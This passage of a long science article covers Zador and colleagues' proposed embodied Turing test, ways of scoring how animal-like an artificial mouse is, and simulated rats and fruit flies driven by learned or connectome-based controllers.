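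Zador is relaxed about the same ignorance. He studied ion channels, the tiny pores that make neurons fire, for part of his graduate work, and told Middlebrooks he saw no reason to put them into an artificial system. He thinks neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave, is obviously important to animals, but says he does not know how to turn it into something a machine could use. He takes one principle at a time, builds it, and sees whether it helps.

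The 2026 paper proposes using robots to separate essential features from accidental ones. Zador and colleagues argue that building a robot forces researchers to define ideas that are vague on paper, and that a neural design taken from one kind of body will fail on a very different one in ways that reveal its hidden assumptions. To tell whether a given feature is essential, researchers would have to build the same agent with and without it and compare both with the animal, using an agreed way of scoring how animal-like a machine's behaviour is.

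## The embodied Turing test: how an artificial animal would be judged

Zador and colleagues propose the embodied Turing test to score how animal-like a machine's behaviour is. In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Zador and colleagues object that this leaves out perception and movement. In their version, an artificial animal passes if its behaviour cannot be told apart from that of its living counterpart.

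The test would differ by species. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The artificial animal can be a robot or a simulation. The authors expect researchers to do most of the early work in simulation, where they can run many trials at once, and to move successful designs into robots later.

The white paper contains two standards. The one in its abstract is artificial animals with "skill levels akin to their living counterparts", while the one in its main figure is behaviour that observers cannot distinguish from the animal's. An artificial beaver that built a better dam than any real beaver, in half the time, would meet the standard of skill but fail the standard of likeness, because observers would notice the difference. Most of the tests researchers have built so far measure skill.

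### From a living animal to a verdict

Zador and colleagues list the ingredients of a test without writing a full protocol. For a mouse, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Researchers choose the species and draw up its ethogram, a catalogue of what the animal does. A mouse walks, rears on its hind legs, grooms, digs, follows walls and runs from danger.
2. They film real mice from several angles, and tracking software turns the video into the positions of the joints in three dimensions.
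3. They put the artificial mouse in a matching arena, with the same objects, food and lighting. If it is a simulation, it needs a body with realistic bones, muscles and tendons.
4. They record the artificial mouse in the same format and compare the two sets of recordings.

Different laboratories could focus on different abilities, such as motor control, memory or social behaviour. The proposal still includes standard challenges with common software interfaces, so that groups can compare their results.

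The white paper also proposes building up to the harder species through a ladder of worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. Neuroscientists already study all of these closely, so they have recordings to compare with and some knowledge of the circuits involved. The order follows evolution. Almost all animals move towards food and away from threats. More advanced abilities include combining smell with sight, returning to a remembered place, weighing a reward against a danger, and handling things precisely. According to the white paper, even worms have most of these abilities to some extent, so a higher rung mostly requires richer versions of the same skills.

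### Scoring with a classifier

The white paper does not specify who or what makes the comparison, and people may be poor judges. In *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test*, an earlier experiment that used the same name, participants watched a Sony AIBO robot dog and could only guess whether a person or software was controlling it. The experimenters concluded that people had too little experience of robots to judge one, not that the software had matched human control.

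A program can do the judging instead. The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Researchers record 1,000 ten-second clips from each of ten real mice and from one artificial mouse. They train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to label each clip "real" or "artificial", and then test it on new clips, half of them real. If $P(x)$ is the probability that a real mouse produces clip $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the artificial one does, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

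$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

The sum is zero only if the two mice produce every clip equally often. Accuracy is then 50%, no better than chance, so 50% seems like the natural pass mark.

A real mouse would fail by that standard, because mice differ in weight and gait, and some groom more or keep closer to the walls. To measure these differences, researchers can train a classifier to tell the first mouse from the other nine, then the second mouse from the other nine, and so on. If the ten accuracies run from 62% to 74%, an artificial mouse that a classifier tells from nine real ones with 71% accuracy should pass, because it stands out no more than a real mouse does, while one at 93% should fail.

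A score of 50% would even be slightly suspicious. An artificial mouse that replayed random clips from all ten animals would score close to that, even though it would groom like one mouse and run like another a moment later. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes the target of Turing's test as average human behaviour, but an artificial individual only has to fall within the range of real individuals.

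The result also depends on how much behavior the classifier sees. Suppose it is right on 60% of single clips. If its mistakes on different clips are independent, a majority vote over 101 clips from the same animal will be right about 98% of the time. An artificial mouse can therefore be hard to tell from a real one over ten seconds but easy to identify after an hour, perhaps because it never gets tired. The real mice must be tested on the same number and length of clips.

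A classifier might also pick out the simulation only because its joints move too smoothly, since tracking software leaves a slight jitter in recordings of real animals. Researchers can prevent this by rendering the simulated mouse as video and running the same tracking software on it. They also need to check that the classifier can detect a known difference, such as a limp, because a poor classifier would pass even a bad simulation.

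In *Building a robotic self*, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026) doubt that a judge's impression is the right thing to measure. They argue that Turing's test measures how readily people attribute intelligence, and that versions based on movement have the same fault, since a robot's looks can sway a judge. One alternative they suggest is to put the robot through known human and animal experiments, in order of difficulty, and see whether it gives the same results.

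One example is the rubber hand illusion. A person who watches someone stroke a rubber hand while feeling matching strokes on their own hidden hand begins to think their hand is closer to the rubber one than it is. Researchers gave a robot the same conflict between sight, touch and joint position, and its estimate of its hand's position also drifted towards the fake hand. They could then compare this drift with that of human participants. Such an error is useful evidence because engineers have no reason to build it in to improve performance. But it covers one small piece of behaviour, so a convincing result would need a single robot that reproduces many such effects.

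### Building things from a pile of parts

Zador and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Charles Ortiz, who ran an AI laboratory at the speech-recognition company Nuance. In *Why We Need a Physically Embodied Turing Test and What It Might Look Like*, a 2016 article in AI Magazine, he proposed a test that combined language, perception, reasoning and action. His proposal grew out of dissatisfaction with Turing's test. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had fooled about a third of its judges by posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa who never answered a question directly. The following January, some fifty researchers met in Austin, Texas, to discuss replacements, as Marcus (2017) recounts in *Am I Human?*.

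The test has two tracks. In the construction track, a robot builds a structure from a pile of parts by following spoken, written and illustrated instructions, like someone assembling flat-pack furniture. In the exploration track, it gets toy blocks and open-ended requests, such as to build a wall, then a house, then a garage attached to the house. At the end of each track, the robot must explain what it did. A sidebar to Marcus's article rated the difficulty "Science-fictional" and called the test cumbersome to run. Ortiz doubted that simulation would fully solve that problem, because real objects slip and real rooms have draughts.

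Despite its name, Ortiz's test is a test of skill. The robot passes if it builds the house, even if nobody would mistake it for a person.

Researchers have since developed simpler tests that resemble both tracks. *BuilderBench* (2025) resembles the exploration track. A simulated robot plays with blocks without supervision, then has to build structures it has never seen. The set contains more than 42 structures, and the algorithms its developers tried in 2025 failed on many of them. The closest match to the construction track is a contest that the robotics conference IROS announced for its 2026 meeting in Pittsburgh. *Can a humanoid assemble a flat‑pack on its own?* describes the contest, in which a humanoid robot has to assemble an IKEA children's table autonomously. The organisers compare its result and time with those of a person assembling the same parts.

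Ortiz had said he did not know how anyone could game his test unless someone posted instructions online for building everything. The IROS organisers promised teams more help than instructions would give, with over 500 recordings of the robot assembling that same table under human control and a simulation of the exact scene. A win would show good two-handed coordination, but little about how the robot would handle an unfamiliar table.

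### Tests borrowed from animal psychology

The Animal-AI environment does more to keep its tests unfamiliar. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) takes its tasks from comparative psychology, the study of what different species can work out. The artificial animal is a sphere with one camera. It can roll forwards and backwards and turn, and it looks for food in a simulated arena that can contain walls, ramps, tunnels, boxes and dangerous zones. The body is deliberately simple so that a failure reflects poor reasoning about the surroundings rather than difficulty controlling the body.

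The researchers designed 300 tests in ten categories, including avoiding harm, finding a way round obstacles, remembering a room after the lights go out, and understanding that food still exists after it rolls out of sight. Nematode worms could solve some of the easiest tests, while only a few animals, such as crows and chimpanzees, have solved the hardest. The organisers of the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition using the tests, kept them secret. Teams could train their agents in any arenas they liked, but the same trained agent had to take every test.

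Humans score close to 100%. Halfway through the 2019 competition, the best entries scored about 40%, doing better at navigation and choosing between foods than at keeping track of hidden objects. That score is seven years old and a poor guide to what current systems could do.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how hidden tests can reveal poor generalization. One agent, trained only on small two-by-two mazes, solved 99% of those but only 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of irregular mazes and 41% of circular ones. A second agent, trained on randomly placed walls and never on a maze, solved 64%, 70%, 53% and 39%, respectively. Beyret and colleagues point out that the second agent's performance fell much less, but despite its varied training, it still did worse than the first on all four kinds of maze.

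Success rates also don't show how an agent succeeds. A later version, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), compared two learning systems and an agent that followed simple hand-written rules on a foraging task. All three did about equally well, and far better than an agent that moved at random. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the hand-written agent and Dreamer-v3, a system that learns a world model. The score alone therefore can't establish whether an artificial animal forages as an animal does.

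### Mice and machines on the same task

Two studies from 2025 put machines and real mice in the same situation. The first was Mouse vs. AI, a competition at the NeurIPS conference. An agent has to reach a target sphere in a simulated landscape. It sees the landscape as a greyscale image of 86 by 155 pixels, which approximates a mouse's eyesight. Real mice did the same task while researchers recorded more than 19,000 neurons in their visual cortex. In one track, an agent's score was the average of its success rate in normal conditions and its success rate under changes it had not trained on, such as fog or different lighting.

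Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* how their team won the navigation track with 95.4%, scoring 96.8% in normal conditions and 94% in altered ones. Their small network had two layers for processing images, while a 24-layer network scored 81% in normal conditions and only 51% in altered ones. In the other track, teams had to predict the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex from their network's internal states. The same team won that track with a much larger network of 17.8 million parameters, so the best navigator and the best predictor of neural activity were different networks. The NeuroAI Turing Test, a separate proposal, would require a model to match both behaviour and neural activity.

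Neither track measured whether the agent moved like a mouse. If an agent found the target more reliably than any mouse, it would get a higher score.

The second study, *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), did compare movement. It placed mice and reinforcement-learning agents in equivalent arenas with a predator that punished them with a puff of air. The places the agents and mice visited overlapped by only 20.9%. The agents mostly took direct routes, while the mice spent much of their time near the entrance, obstacles and walls, often waiting and watching before they moved. Mice avoided the predator after one puff of air, but agents usually needed several.

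A classifier could tell the agents from the mice within a few clips, so the agents would fail a test of likeness badly. The comparison also showed what behavior the agents lacked. The mice gather information about a danger in a way that looks like hesitation. Measuring the success rate on an easy route would not have revealed this difference.

### A behavioural substrate in place of tasks

In *Beyond Tasks*, Menik and Jayalath (2026) want robots to learn something close to this caution. They argue that robot learning concentrates on separate tasks and neglects what animals do all the time. Animals notice things, explore, avoid hazards, keep a suitable distance from others, and start and stop interacting with them. Menik and Jayalath call these abilities an "ethological behavioral substrate" and place it between low-level skills such as balance and grasping and high-level ones such as using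 tools or following instructions.

The difficult part is coordination. A robot carrying a fragile cup across a kitchen may have excellent grip and balance, but it also has to stop when a toddler runs in front of it, then continue afterwards. The proposed benchmarks would test whether the robot's behaviour stays coherent over weeks of competing demands like these. Another suggestion is to fit animals with sensor harnesses to collect examples of how, say, a dog hears a noise, turns to look, and decides whether it matters.

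They propose starting with robotic pets, because a pet does not need precise hands and its owner will accept some odd behaviour. That tolerance makes the robots easier to build but harder to judge. People in the AIBO experiment could not tell software from a human operator, and an affectionate owner is likely to be more forgiving. The proposal includes no experiments, so whether such a substrate would help a robot learn harder skills remains open. Still, its emphasis on timescales of hours and weeks usefully corrects the white paper's examples, since an artificial squirrel could jump perfectly and still ignore a hawk.

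### What a pass would prove

Robert French made the main objection to tests of likeness long before anyone proposed the embodied Turing test. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990), he imagines an island whose inhabitants have seen no flying animals except seagulls. Two philosophers there decide that a machine can certainly fly if they can never tell it from a seagull on radar. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, which can fly. The test detects only flying exactly as a seagull does, and French concluded that Turing's test likewise detects only human intelligence. Hayes went further in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, writing that passing Turing's test was not a sensible goal for AI.

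Zador and colleagues can accept much of this, because they want to build the seagull. But they also present the test as a route to general intelligence, and a test of likeness rewards copying an animal's quirks as well as its skills. *Normality and the Turing Test* gives a human example, in which typing errors at a human rate help a machine pass without making it more intelligent. An artificial mouse would have to fidget and groom at the right rates, and researchers could spend years on habits that are no use to a robot. But the mice that waited by the wall show that what looks like a quirk can be a skill. Researchers would do best to report both how well the artificial animal did and how easily a classifier picked it out, then study the cases where it does well on one measure and badly on the other.

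French also complained that Turing's test doesn't allow for degrees of success. The classifier version does, since an artificial mouse that a classifier detects 80% of the time is closer to passing than one it detects 99% of the time.

Another problem is that passing the tests for several species may not require a general system. One system could pass as a beaver, another as a squirrel and a third as a mouse, and all three would be specialists. Zador and colleagues, however, think moving from one species to the next "may be straightforward" because animals evolve new sensorimotor skills quickly, which suggests that species share a solid common core.

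Nobody has tested this, and it may not hold. Evolution modifies animals that already share the core, but a system that reproduces a rat's behaviour may do so in some other way that doesn't transfer to a squirrel. To find out, researchers could put a controller that passes as a rat into a squirrel's body, allow it a limited amount of practice, and compare it with a controller that starts from nothing. If the first learned much faster, the ladder would be a sensible route to general ability. The Animal-AI rule that one agent must take every test could also apply here, with one system tested on several species.

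### The lowest rung

No artificial animal is recognised as having passed any rung, including the worm, partly because there is still no official test with an agreed list of behaviours, a shared set of recordings and a pass mark. The white paper stated that no system was close to passing.

The worm level is harder than it may seem. *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, and the simulated worm of 1993 could already move and steer. But the living worm's ethogram also includes finding food by smell, backing away from a touch on the head, and learning to avoid bacteria that have made it ill. Even genetically identical worms raised in the same way behave somewhat differently, so individual variation can serve as a yardstick here too. Laboratories can film hundreds of worms on a dish at little cost, which makes this the easiest level at which to find out whether the test works.

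## Virtual animals: simulated bodies and the controllers that drive them

A simulated worm that could attempt such a test already exists. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) reviews BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that connects a neural network wired like the worm's nervous system to a body with muscles placed where the animal's are. It zigzags towards an attractive target much as living worms do. BAAIWorm is a virtual animal, meaning a physics simulation of an animal's body driven by an artificial controller. Other groups have simulated zebrafish, salamanders and jellyfish, but the most detailed comparisons with living animals come from simulated rats and fruit flies.

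### From a filmed rat to a simulated one

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, first filmed real rats moving freely around a circular arena, collecting 607 hours of recordings with six cameras. Tracking software located 23 landmarks on each rat's body in three dimensions, and a second program fitted a model skeleton to those landmarks in every frame to get the angle of each joint.

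The skeleton came from Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues' *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019). It has 67 bones, with dimensions averaged from seven rats, according to *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, which reuses the body. The version in the 2024 study has 74 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and its controller can act on 38 of them.

The skeleton moves inside MuJoCo, a physics engine that roboticists and neuroscientists share. The name is short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact". At each small step in time it solves an equation of the form

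$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q, v) = \tau + J(q)^{\top} f,$$

where $q$ is the position of the body and its joints, $v$ is how fast they are moving, and $M$ describes how the body's mass is spread out in that pose. The term $c$ covers gravity and the forces that arise from the motion itself. On the right are $\tau$, the turning forces or torques that the controller applies at the joints, and $f$, the forces from touching the ground, which $J$ converts into their effect on each joint. MuJoCo works out the acceleration $\dot v$, moves the body a little, and starts again. The same torque at the hip therefore has one result when the rat stands on four legs and another when it has reared up on two.

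The controller is an inverse dynamics model, a neural network that computes the torques needed to follow a target movement. It runs fifty times a second. Its inputs are the state of the virtual body, including joint angles, joint speeds and readings from simulated force and motion sensors, and the real rat's recorded movement over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds, depending on the version. The first part of the network compresses the recorded movement into 60 numbers and adds random noise. The second part combines the result with the state of the body and outputs 38 torques.

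Nobody can measure the torque at every joint of a running rat, so the researchers had no correct answers to train on. They used reinforcement learning and rewarded the network for ending up close to the real animal. Researchers usually write such an imitation reward as

$$r_t = \sum_k w_k \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{k,t} - \hat x_{k,t}\rVert^2}{\sigma_k^2}\right).$$

Here $x_{k,t}$ is a feature of the virtual body at time $t$, $\hat x_{k,t}$ is the same feature of the real body, $w_k$ is the weight of that feature, and $\sigma_k$ sets how strict the comparison is. A perfect match earns the full $w_k$, and an error as large as $\sigma_k$ earns about 37% of it. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a later version of the pipeline, uses four kinds of feature: the position of the trunk, its orientation, the joint angles, and the positions of the ends of the limbs. During training, the virtual animals learned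 to keep the trunk in the right place before they learned to match the limbs. The same software also trained controllers for a fly, a stick insect, a worm and a mouse's arm.

### What the virtual rat showed

Aldarondo and colleagues trained their networks on 847 five-second clips, then ran them on all 607 hours of recordings. The virtual rat walked, reared and groomed much as the real rats had, including in recordings it had not trained on. Most of its error came from slow drift, as small mistakes in the body's position added up. Giving the best networks a longer view of the upcoming movement made them less likely to fail but also less exact.

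The virtual rat does not choose its own movements. A recording of a real rat supplies the next fraction of a second of movement, and the network has to reproduce it without falling over. This would give the virtual rat an unfair advantage in the embodied Turing test, like an artificial mouse that replays clips of real ones. The 2019 virtual rodent of Merel and colleagues had the opposite limitation. It had the same kind of body and was rewarded for completing tasks, such as foraging in a maze, so it had to choose its own movements, but nothing required them to look like a rat's.

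Because the virtual rat imitates the movements of real rats, researchers can also compare what happens inside the two controllers. Aldarondo and colleagues recorded 1,177 neurons in the rats' motor cortex and 2,654 in the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. These counts come from their 2025 correction, which restored good recordings that a software bug had discarded. The correction did not change the conclusions. Activity inside the virtual rat's network, an inverse dynamics model, predicted the firing of these neurons better than joint angles, joint speeds, forces or any other measurement of the rat's movement did. Networks trained to predict the result of an action, or to forecast what came next, did not do better than the inverse dynamics model.

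To test whether the body made a difference, the researchers trained new controllers for simulated rats with between half and twice the normal mass, and for rats whose heads were too light or too heavy for their bodies. Many of these controllers imitated less well, and many predicted the activity of real neurons less well. This suggests that part of the match came from learning the physics of a rat's body. It doesn't prove that the two brain regions compute inverse dynamics, and Aldarondo and colleagues point out that the same pattern of activity could serve learning or some other kind of control.

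### A fly that walks and flies

*Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated fly whose shape and mass are based on measurements of real flies. The researchers took a fly apart, dissolved the soft tissue, stained the shell and imaged the pieces under a confocal microscope. From these images they built a model with 67 parts and 102 degrees of freedom. To find the mass of each part, they weighed 52 flies together, then removed the wings, legs, heads and thoraxes in turn, weighing what was left each time. The average whole fly weighed just under a milligram.

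Simulating a fly also requires forces that a rat simulation can omit. The researchers added an approximate model of the air and gripping pads for walking on walls and ceilings. They then trained one controller to fly and another to walk.

The flight controller learned from 216 trajectories of real flies, about 43 seconds in total. It received 62 numbers describing the body's motion and the desired course, and its 12 outputs set the wing torques, the angles of the head and abdomen, and the wingbeat rate. A fixed pattern taken from hovering flies supplied a basic stroke for the network to adjust. On 56 new trajectories, the controller's typical position error was 0.25 millimetres, about a twelfth of the fly's length, and its typical orientation error was under five degrees.

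Walking required more control, with a network that took 286 inputs and produced 59 outputs. The network had no built-in gait, but after training on about 13,000 clips it kept at least three of the simulated fly's legs on the ground and put more down as the fly slowed, as real flies do. The training data were limited because a single camera had filmed the walking flies from above, so the researchers had to infer the height of every joint.

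Vaxenburg and colleagues then froze the flight controller and trained a second network to send it steering commands, using input from two low-resolution simulated eyes. Together, the two networks guided the simulated fly along a winding trench without hitting the walls. The second network did not have to learn how to flap, and animals have a similar division of labour.

NeuroMechFly, from Pavan Ramdya's laboratory in Lausanne, is the other widely used simulated fly. Its shape comes from X-ray scans, and it has 65 segments and 122 degrees of freedom, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The first version could walk and groom. The second added sight and smell, and it walks using a hand-written low-level controller and navigates using a trained one. In one experiment, a model of the fly's visual system, with wiring taken from the real brain, guided one simulated fly as it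 followed another.

### Controllers wired from the connectome

The other networks in these flies don't particularly resemble a fly's brain. Researchers could make them more similar by using a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. According to Zador and colleagues, the fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In September 2025, the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* described attempts to match the controllers of simulated flies to this anatomy as still at an early stage. Several groups have since used the fly's wiring to control a body.

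Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, kept the wiring fixed and trained everything around it. Each neuron $v$ in their model, FlyGM, holds a list of 32 numbers $H_t[v]$, which changes according to

$$H_{t+1}[v] = f\!\left(\sum_u W_{vu} H_t[u],\ \eta_v\right).$$

$W_{vu}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, made negative if the connection is inhibitory. Training sets the function $f$, which all the neurons share, and $\eta_v$, which describes neuron $v$. It also sets an encoder that feeds sensory signals into the network and a decoder that turns its output neurons' activity into movements. FlyGM was trained first to imitate the ordinary neural networks that drive Vaxenburg's fly, then with rewards.

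The wiring seems to have helped. When the fly had to walk and turn sharply, its heading was off by an average of 8.3 degrees with FlyGM. The average error was 13.6 degrees for a network with the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners, 13.9 for an ordinary network with more adjustable parameters, and 125 for a fully random network. FlyGM also learned faster. The comparison networks had connections of equal strength, which could have put them at a disadvantage, but Jin and colleagues report that FlyGM still did better when they removed its synapse counts.

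This makes the connectome a good starting point for learning to move, but it doesn't show that the fly's brain moves its body this way. Jin and colleagues treat the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, while another model from the same year treats it as inhibitory, so even the sign of a connection can be the modeller's choice. The map they used also omits the nerve cord, which contains the leg motor neurons, so the trained decoder has to perform the cord's function.

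In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated a fly's nervous system without training it. They used a newer map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons in their version. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold, with settings from an earlier published model. Inside NeuroMechFly, the network guided the fly to 95% of 32 odour sources hidden among obstacles. The fly reached 18% with shuffled wiring, and 2% when the researchers replayed its leg commands with its senses switched off. They concluded that navigation needed both the measured wiring and sensory feedback.

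A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *The cyborg fly* and found a simpler explanation. In the original, a hand-written rule turns the fly towards an odour by slowing the legs on the side where the odour is stronger. The network contributed only one number to this steering, a measure of how attractive the odour is. With the rule off, the rebuilt fly found 1.9 of the 32 sources, the same as a fly wandering at random. With the rule on and the number fixed at "attractive", it found 23.5 sources with the intact network, 22.9 with a shuffled one, and 24.8 with one that lacked the fly's main centre for learning about odours.

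The rebuild isn't an exact copy, since it reached only 71% of sources with the original settings and Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the published description. It is still strong evidence against attributing the 95% result to a navigation circuit. Shuffling the wiring had mostly destroyed the one number that switched the rule on.

Muñoz Arias also simulated two whole nervous systems, one from a female fly and one from a male, and the results were better for simpler behaviour. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend. When a simulated push bent a leg joint, sensory neurons activated the motor neurons that resist it. Feeding survived when Muñoz Arias swapped connections between neurons of the same type, but nearly vanished when he shuffled the synapse counts, so the counts carry information. But neither fly could stand up or walk on six legs, and in free flight both tipped over within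 about a quarter of a second. For walking and stable flight, Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers that could take commands such as "turn left" from the wiring.

| Simulation | Measured in animals | Fitted or chosen by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual rat (Aldarondo and colleagues) | Bone sizes; 607 hours of movement | The whole controller; torques in place of muscles |
| Whole-body fly (Vaxenburg and colleagues) | Body shape and masses; trajectories of walking and flying flies | The controllers; strength of the air forces |
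| FlyGM (Jin and colleagues) | Brain wiring and synapse counts | Neuron properties, encoder and decoder; sign of each connection by transmitter |
| Odour-seeking fly (Minnick and colleagues) | Wiring of brain and nerve cord | Rules linking odours and leg neurons to the gait; one synapse class, weakened for the learning tests |
| Two whole nervous systems (Muñoz Arias) | Wiring of a female and a male fly | One strength per synapse for each fly; edits to the wiring; walking and flight controllers |

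Modelers cannot easily avoid choosing a synapse strength. Muñoz Arias counted 41.8 million synapses in the female's map and 124 million in the male's, though the two flies have similar numbers of neurons, and so had to give each synapse in the female a larger effect. A map also leaves out most electrical connections and the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. When Minnick and colleagues tested a well-known escape pathway, the signal did not reach the jump muscle's motor neuron until they added the missing electrical connection by hand.

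### What the body contributes

In The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, the neuroscientists Bing Brunton and John Tuthill object to modelling the brain as though it sat in a jar, and stress three features of animals that such models tend to leave out.

One is feedback, both between movement and sensing and within the nervous system, where signals rarely run in only one direction from eye to muscle. Another is biomechanics, which Brunton and Tuthill illustrate with a video of a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock. Eddies shed by the rock bend the trout's flexible body, and the bending pushes it forward without any neural activity. A researcher who saw only the movement might look for a brain circuit that produces it.

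Their last feature, modularity, is the most useful for building these simulations. Nervous systems have bottlenecks, such as the motor neurons, which carry every command to the muscles. Researchers can therefore build the parts on either side of a bottleneck separately, at different levels of detail and from different data, then join them. Muñoz Arias used the motor neuron bottleneck to keep the same fly nervous system while replacing the muscles with motors and springs.

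In that swap, the reflex that resists a push on the leg persisted in 39 of 40 combinations of motors and muscles. Walking speed under the engineered controller varied from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second, depending on how quickly the simulated muscles or motors could respond. A circuit for a simple reflex can evidently work in an unfamiliar body, but a gait depends on the body that performs it.

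Animals show what Zador and colleagues hope to gain by designing a robot's body and controller together. An owl's hearing is tuned to the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, which depends on the shape of its head. Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe a simulated jellyfish whose muscle signal spreads across the bell at the same speed as the bell springs back, so the two resonate and swimming takes less effort. Changing either the signal or the bell's stiffness would waste energy.

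Researchers who build virtual animals have not yet tested whether designing the body and controller together gives better results. They copy a finished body from nature and fit a controller to it. The experiments that altered the rats' mass come closest, but their controllers had to copy the movements of normal rats, and a rat twice as heavy has good reasons to move differently. A fair test would let the body and controller change together, then compare the result with the best controller for a fixed body.

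### How far off the digital twins are

Zador and colleagues want the digital twins in their 2026 programme to have bodies, because a wiring map cannot produce behaviour without an accurate body. Work on the fly is the furthest along. Researchers have mapped its whole nervous system in two animals, and the first simulations show reflexes and, under some settings, rhythms in individual legs. None of the fly simulations described here meets Wang-Chen and Ramdya's definition of a digital twin, which is a model of one particular animal that researchers keep updating with measurements from it. Muñoz Arias put a male's nervous system into a body modelled on a female, and used different bodies for walking and flying, so the simulated fly cannot take off.

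The coarse mouse twin, due within five years, would model a brain of about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as the fly's. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a detailed map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, well under one per cent of the brain. A coarse twin doesn't need to include every synapse, so it may well be finished on time, but the programme doesn't specify what it would have to do. The fly's example suggests requiring more than getting a simulation to run, since having the complete map of the fly did not lead to walking.

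A twin of a primate brain is due in ten years, and a functional human one, including the nerves outside the brain, in twenty. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than a thousand times as many as the mouse's. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Zador, judged in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) that detailed simulation of the brain's biology was probably many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently. Their embodied twin is instead a model that learns to predict how recordings of brain activity and behaviour continue, then controls a simulated body. This approach needs far more recordings but no complete wiring map, and may be the only one that fits the timetable for primates.

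### Where the simulations go wrong

Neither the virtual rat nor Vaxenburg's fly has muscles. Their controllers apply a torque or a target position at each joint, while an animal has several muscles pulling on the same joint and can produce one movement with many combinations of them. A controller trained on torques never has to choose among those combinations. Vaxenburg and colleagues warn against treating the signals sent to the fly's joints as biologically meaningful and recommend interpreting only the resulting forces. Adding muscles is slow because researchers have to find where each one attaches, approximate how its tendons wrap around the joint, and measure how it responds. Wang-Chen and Ramdya report that modellers often leave joint strength as a free parameter because it is hard to measure.

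The bodies are also mostly rigid, which matters most where they touch something. A hand needs soft fingertips to hold a fragile cup, and simulating soft materials takes much more computation than simulating hard ones. Fluids are even harder to simulate. Vaxenburg and colleagues replaced the full physics of air with five simplified forces and adjusted their strength until the fly could hover. The result held up when they changed those strengths by 20%, but they had fitted the strengths to hovering. Muñoz Arias later tested the same body in free flight and found that a spin slowed by half within about half a wingbeat, compared with about two wingbeats in real flies. A controller that works in this simulated air may therefore not work in real air.

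Simulations can produce numerical errors that look like behaviour. One of Muñoz Arias's motor-driven flies drifted sideways as it walked because the time step, a tenth of a millisecond, was too large for the physics. Wang-Chen and Ramdya warn that simulations produce plausible results so easily that researchers can trust them too much.

Good imitation can also come from a mechanism the animal does not use. Brunton and Tuthill's example is the trout. Even a dead one can swim upstream, so a network may learn to swim in a way that has nothing to do with the fish's brain. Making the imitation more accurate does not solve the problem, because the reward only compares movements. It helps more to check something the reward left out. The recordings from rat neurons are one such check, and Vaxenburg and colleagues had another in their simulated fly's wing strokes. They rewarded the fly for following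 the right path and turning its body correctly, but not for matching real wing angles. Its wing strokes still resembled those of real flies, including the small differences between left and right that produce a turn. But comparing only the flight paths would have missed a difference in flapping rate, which real flies changed by up to 40 beats a second during manoeuvres and the simulated fly by no more than about 10.

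## Innate structure, layered control and learning that continues

The simulated fly of Vaxenburg and colleagues needed thousands of recorded clips to learn to walk, but a colt walks within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, uses such cases to argue that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and little from clever learning. Animals also keep learning throughout their lives, and they control their bodies in layers, with fast reflexes beneath slow planning. Foundation models mostly lack innate behaviour, lifelong learning and layered control.

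### What an animal inherits

Zador compared the labelled data used to train AI with what a child could collect. One system that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million labelled examples, and a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for about a year to get as many answers. Many AI researchers, including Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, concluded that children must learn mostly from unlabelled experience. Zador replied that some animals function well within a day of birth, which is too little time for even an excellent learning method.

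The clearest evidence for innate structure comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

Inherited and learned abilities usually work together. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, their hippocampus forms a map of the space straight away, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the rat has to learn what goes on the map in each new place. Zador imagines two species that end up equally competent. The one that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth will outcompete the one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. But a fruit-eating animal can inherit only a tendency to look for trees, because its genome can't record where the local fruit trees are.

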